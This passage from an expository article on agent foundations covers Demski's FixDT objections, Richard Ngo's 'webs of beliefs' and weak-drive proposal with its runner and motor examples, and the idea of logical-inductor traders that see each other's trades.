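The executives therefore tell their reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10 percent. In the illustration, a forecast of 100 becomes a report of 90, about 94.5 runs follow, and the numbers fall from week to week. But the reports are no longer calibrated, and Demski asks why anyone would still call them probabilities. Viewers may also notice the cut and mentally reverse it, and then the runs start increasing again.

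The second objection raises the question of how the world detects the agent's probabilities, which FixDT leaves open even though it assumes that the world responds to them. The bias will affect a predictor that reads only the reported numbers, but not one that works out what the agent really expects.

### Webs of beliefs

In 2026, Richard Ngo proposed a different way to reach a good fixed point. He informally models an agent as a web of beliefs, each usually consistent with its neighbours but not necessarily with the whole web. He compares the connections to an inductor's traders, which also impose local constraints on prices, but he wants to add layers in which concepts build on other concepts. He has not worked out what it would mean for a statement about such concepts to be true, since traders are more or less profitable rather than simply right or wrong.

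Ngo keeps Demski's idea that an action is a belief that comes true because something carries it out. A person's arm moves because the nervous system responds to the belief that it will. Other people can also carry out a belief, as when a candidate's sincere confidence of winning an election persuades them to help. Ngo thinks this explains why people procrastinate. They can judge an action best without expecting to do it, because their expectations also depend on old habits and their view of themselves. A former alcoholic who builds an identity around being sober strengthens a prediction that will keep him from drinking.

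He objects to the way FixDT chooses, because an agent would have to find every fixed point of its beliefs before taking any action. Active inference avoids this search by treating a goal as a belief held at an artificially high probability. Ngo shows what goes wrong with a runner who is considering whether to train for a race. The runner has a 0.36 chance of winning with training and 0.04 without it. If the probability of training is 0.25, the overall chance of winning is

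0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12.

Suppose the runner represents the goal by fixing the probability of winning at 0.28. To be consistent with this, the probability of training must rise to 0.75. But a runner who wants to win should train with certainty, and the 0.75 depends only on the arbitrary choice of 0.28. If the runner instead fixes the probability of winning at 0.50, no probability of training is consistent with that, and the runner would have to adopt false beliefs about how much training helps.

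Ngo therefore replaces fixed goals with small pressures he calls drives. A drive pushes the probability of winning upwards, while evidence constrains other beliefs. The runner has evidence about the value of training, so the 0.36 and the 0.04 barely move. Any probability of training is self-fulfilling, so evidence doesn't constrain it, and the drive can raise it almost to 1. If the drive distorts the 0.36 by 0.01, for example, training becomes almost certain and the runner expects to win with a probability of about 0.37. A drive a tenth as strong still makes training almost certain but distorts the estimate by only 0.001, so Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which drives become arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence. He credits a version of this idea to a researcher known as Davidad.

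Ngo acknowledges that such an agent might get stuck at a poor equilibrium because it has no way to jump to a better one. With the smooth motor response from the earlier table, this happens if the agent expects the motor to stay off and its drive is too weak. The drive adds a fixed amount to the probability that the motor's response would justify. A drive of 0.02 raises the probability of "on" only to about 0.021, and the agent escapes only if the drive exceeds about 0.096. An agent with arbitrarily weak drives therefore stays stuck.

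The runner did not have this problem because every probability of training was self-fulfilling and none was attracting. Ngo's proposal conflicts with Demski's argument about learning. Weak drives can move an agent freely among fixed points that are not attracting, but those points are hard to learn, and the attracting ones, which are easier to learn, hold the agent in place.

Ngo tentatively proposes that the agent explore hypothetical situations without interference from its existing beliefs, then gradually shift probability towards a better equilibrium. He thinks belief webs implicitly follow evidential decision theory, which has trouble separating hypotheticals from existing beliefs. A commenter suggested that a web with many more beliefs than its decisions require would always have some room to improve. Ngo partly agreed, but said a larger web also gives an agent more ways to get trapped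 by its own beliefs.

Ngo hopes eventually to treat agents themselves as patterns in one huge web that is far from equilibrium and includes all intelligent beings. An agent would be a densely connected region of the web that trusts changes from inside itself much more than changes from outside. On this view, players can share their beliefs to any degree. Two copies of a program with one inductor would form a single dense region, while two strangers with separate inductors would form two regions with few links between them. Ngo has not yet defined such a region mathematically.

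The 2026 proposal that interprets trader order as preference also treats actions as self-fulfilling beliefs. It considers whether an agent might feel that it is choosing because it does not yet know how its own beliefs will settle. But a logical inductor's prices converge, so on this account the agent would lose its capacity for choice as it became more rational. Ngo suggested that choice might instead come from the many fixed points available in an older theory of self-referring probabilities.

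### Traders that see each other's trades

In an ordinary inductor, traders affect each other only through prices. One trader can try to predict another, because the market also prices sentences about what traders will do. But a trader can adopt a policy of doing the opposite whenever the market assigns too high a probability to its next order, much as Garrabrant's simplest agent does. Ngo points out that this limits how precisely prices can reveal traders' plans.

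Garrabrant suggested to him that traders could instead see each other's trades before they happen and base their own orders on them. The algorithm would then have to find a fixed point of the trades as well as the prices. For example, if one trader buys one share plus half of what a second trader buys, and the second buys half of what the first buys, the only consistent orders are 4/3 of a share for the first and 2/3 for the second. But if each trader buys exactly as much as the other, any amount is consistent, and the algorithm needs a further rule to choose one.
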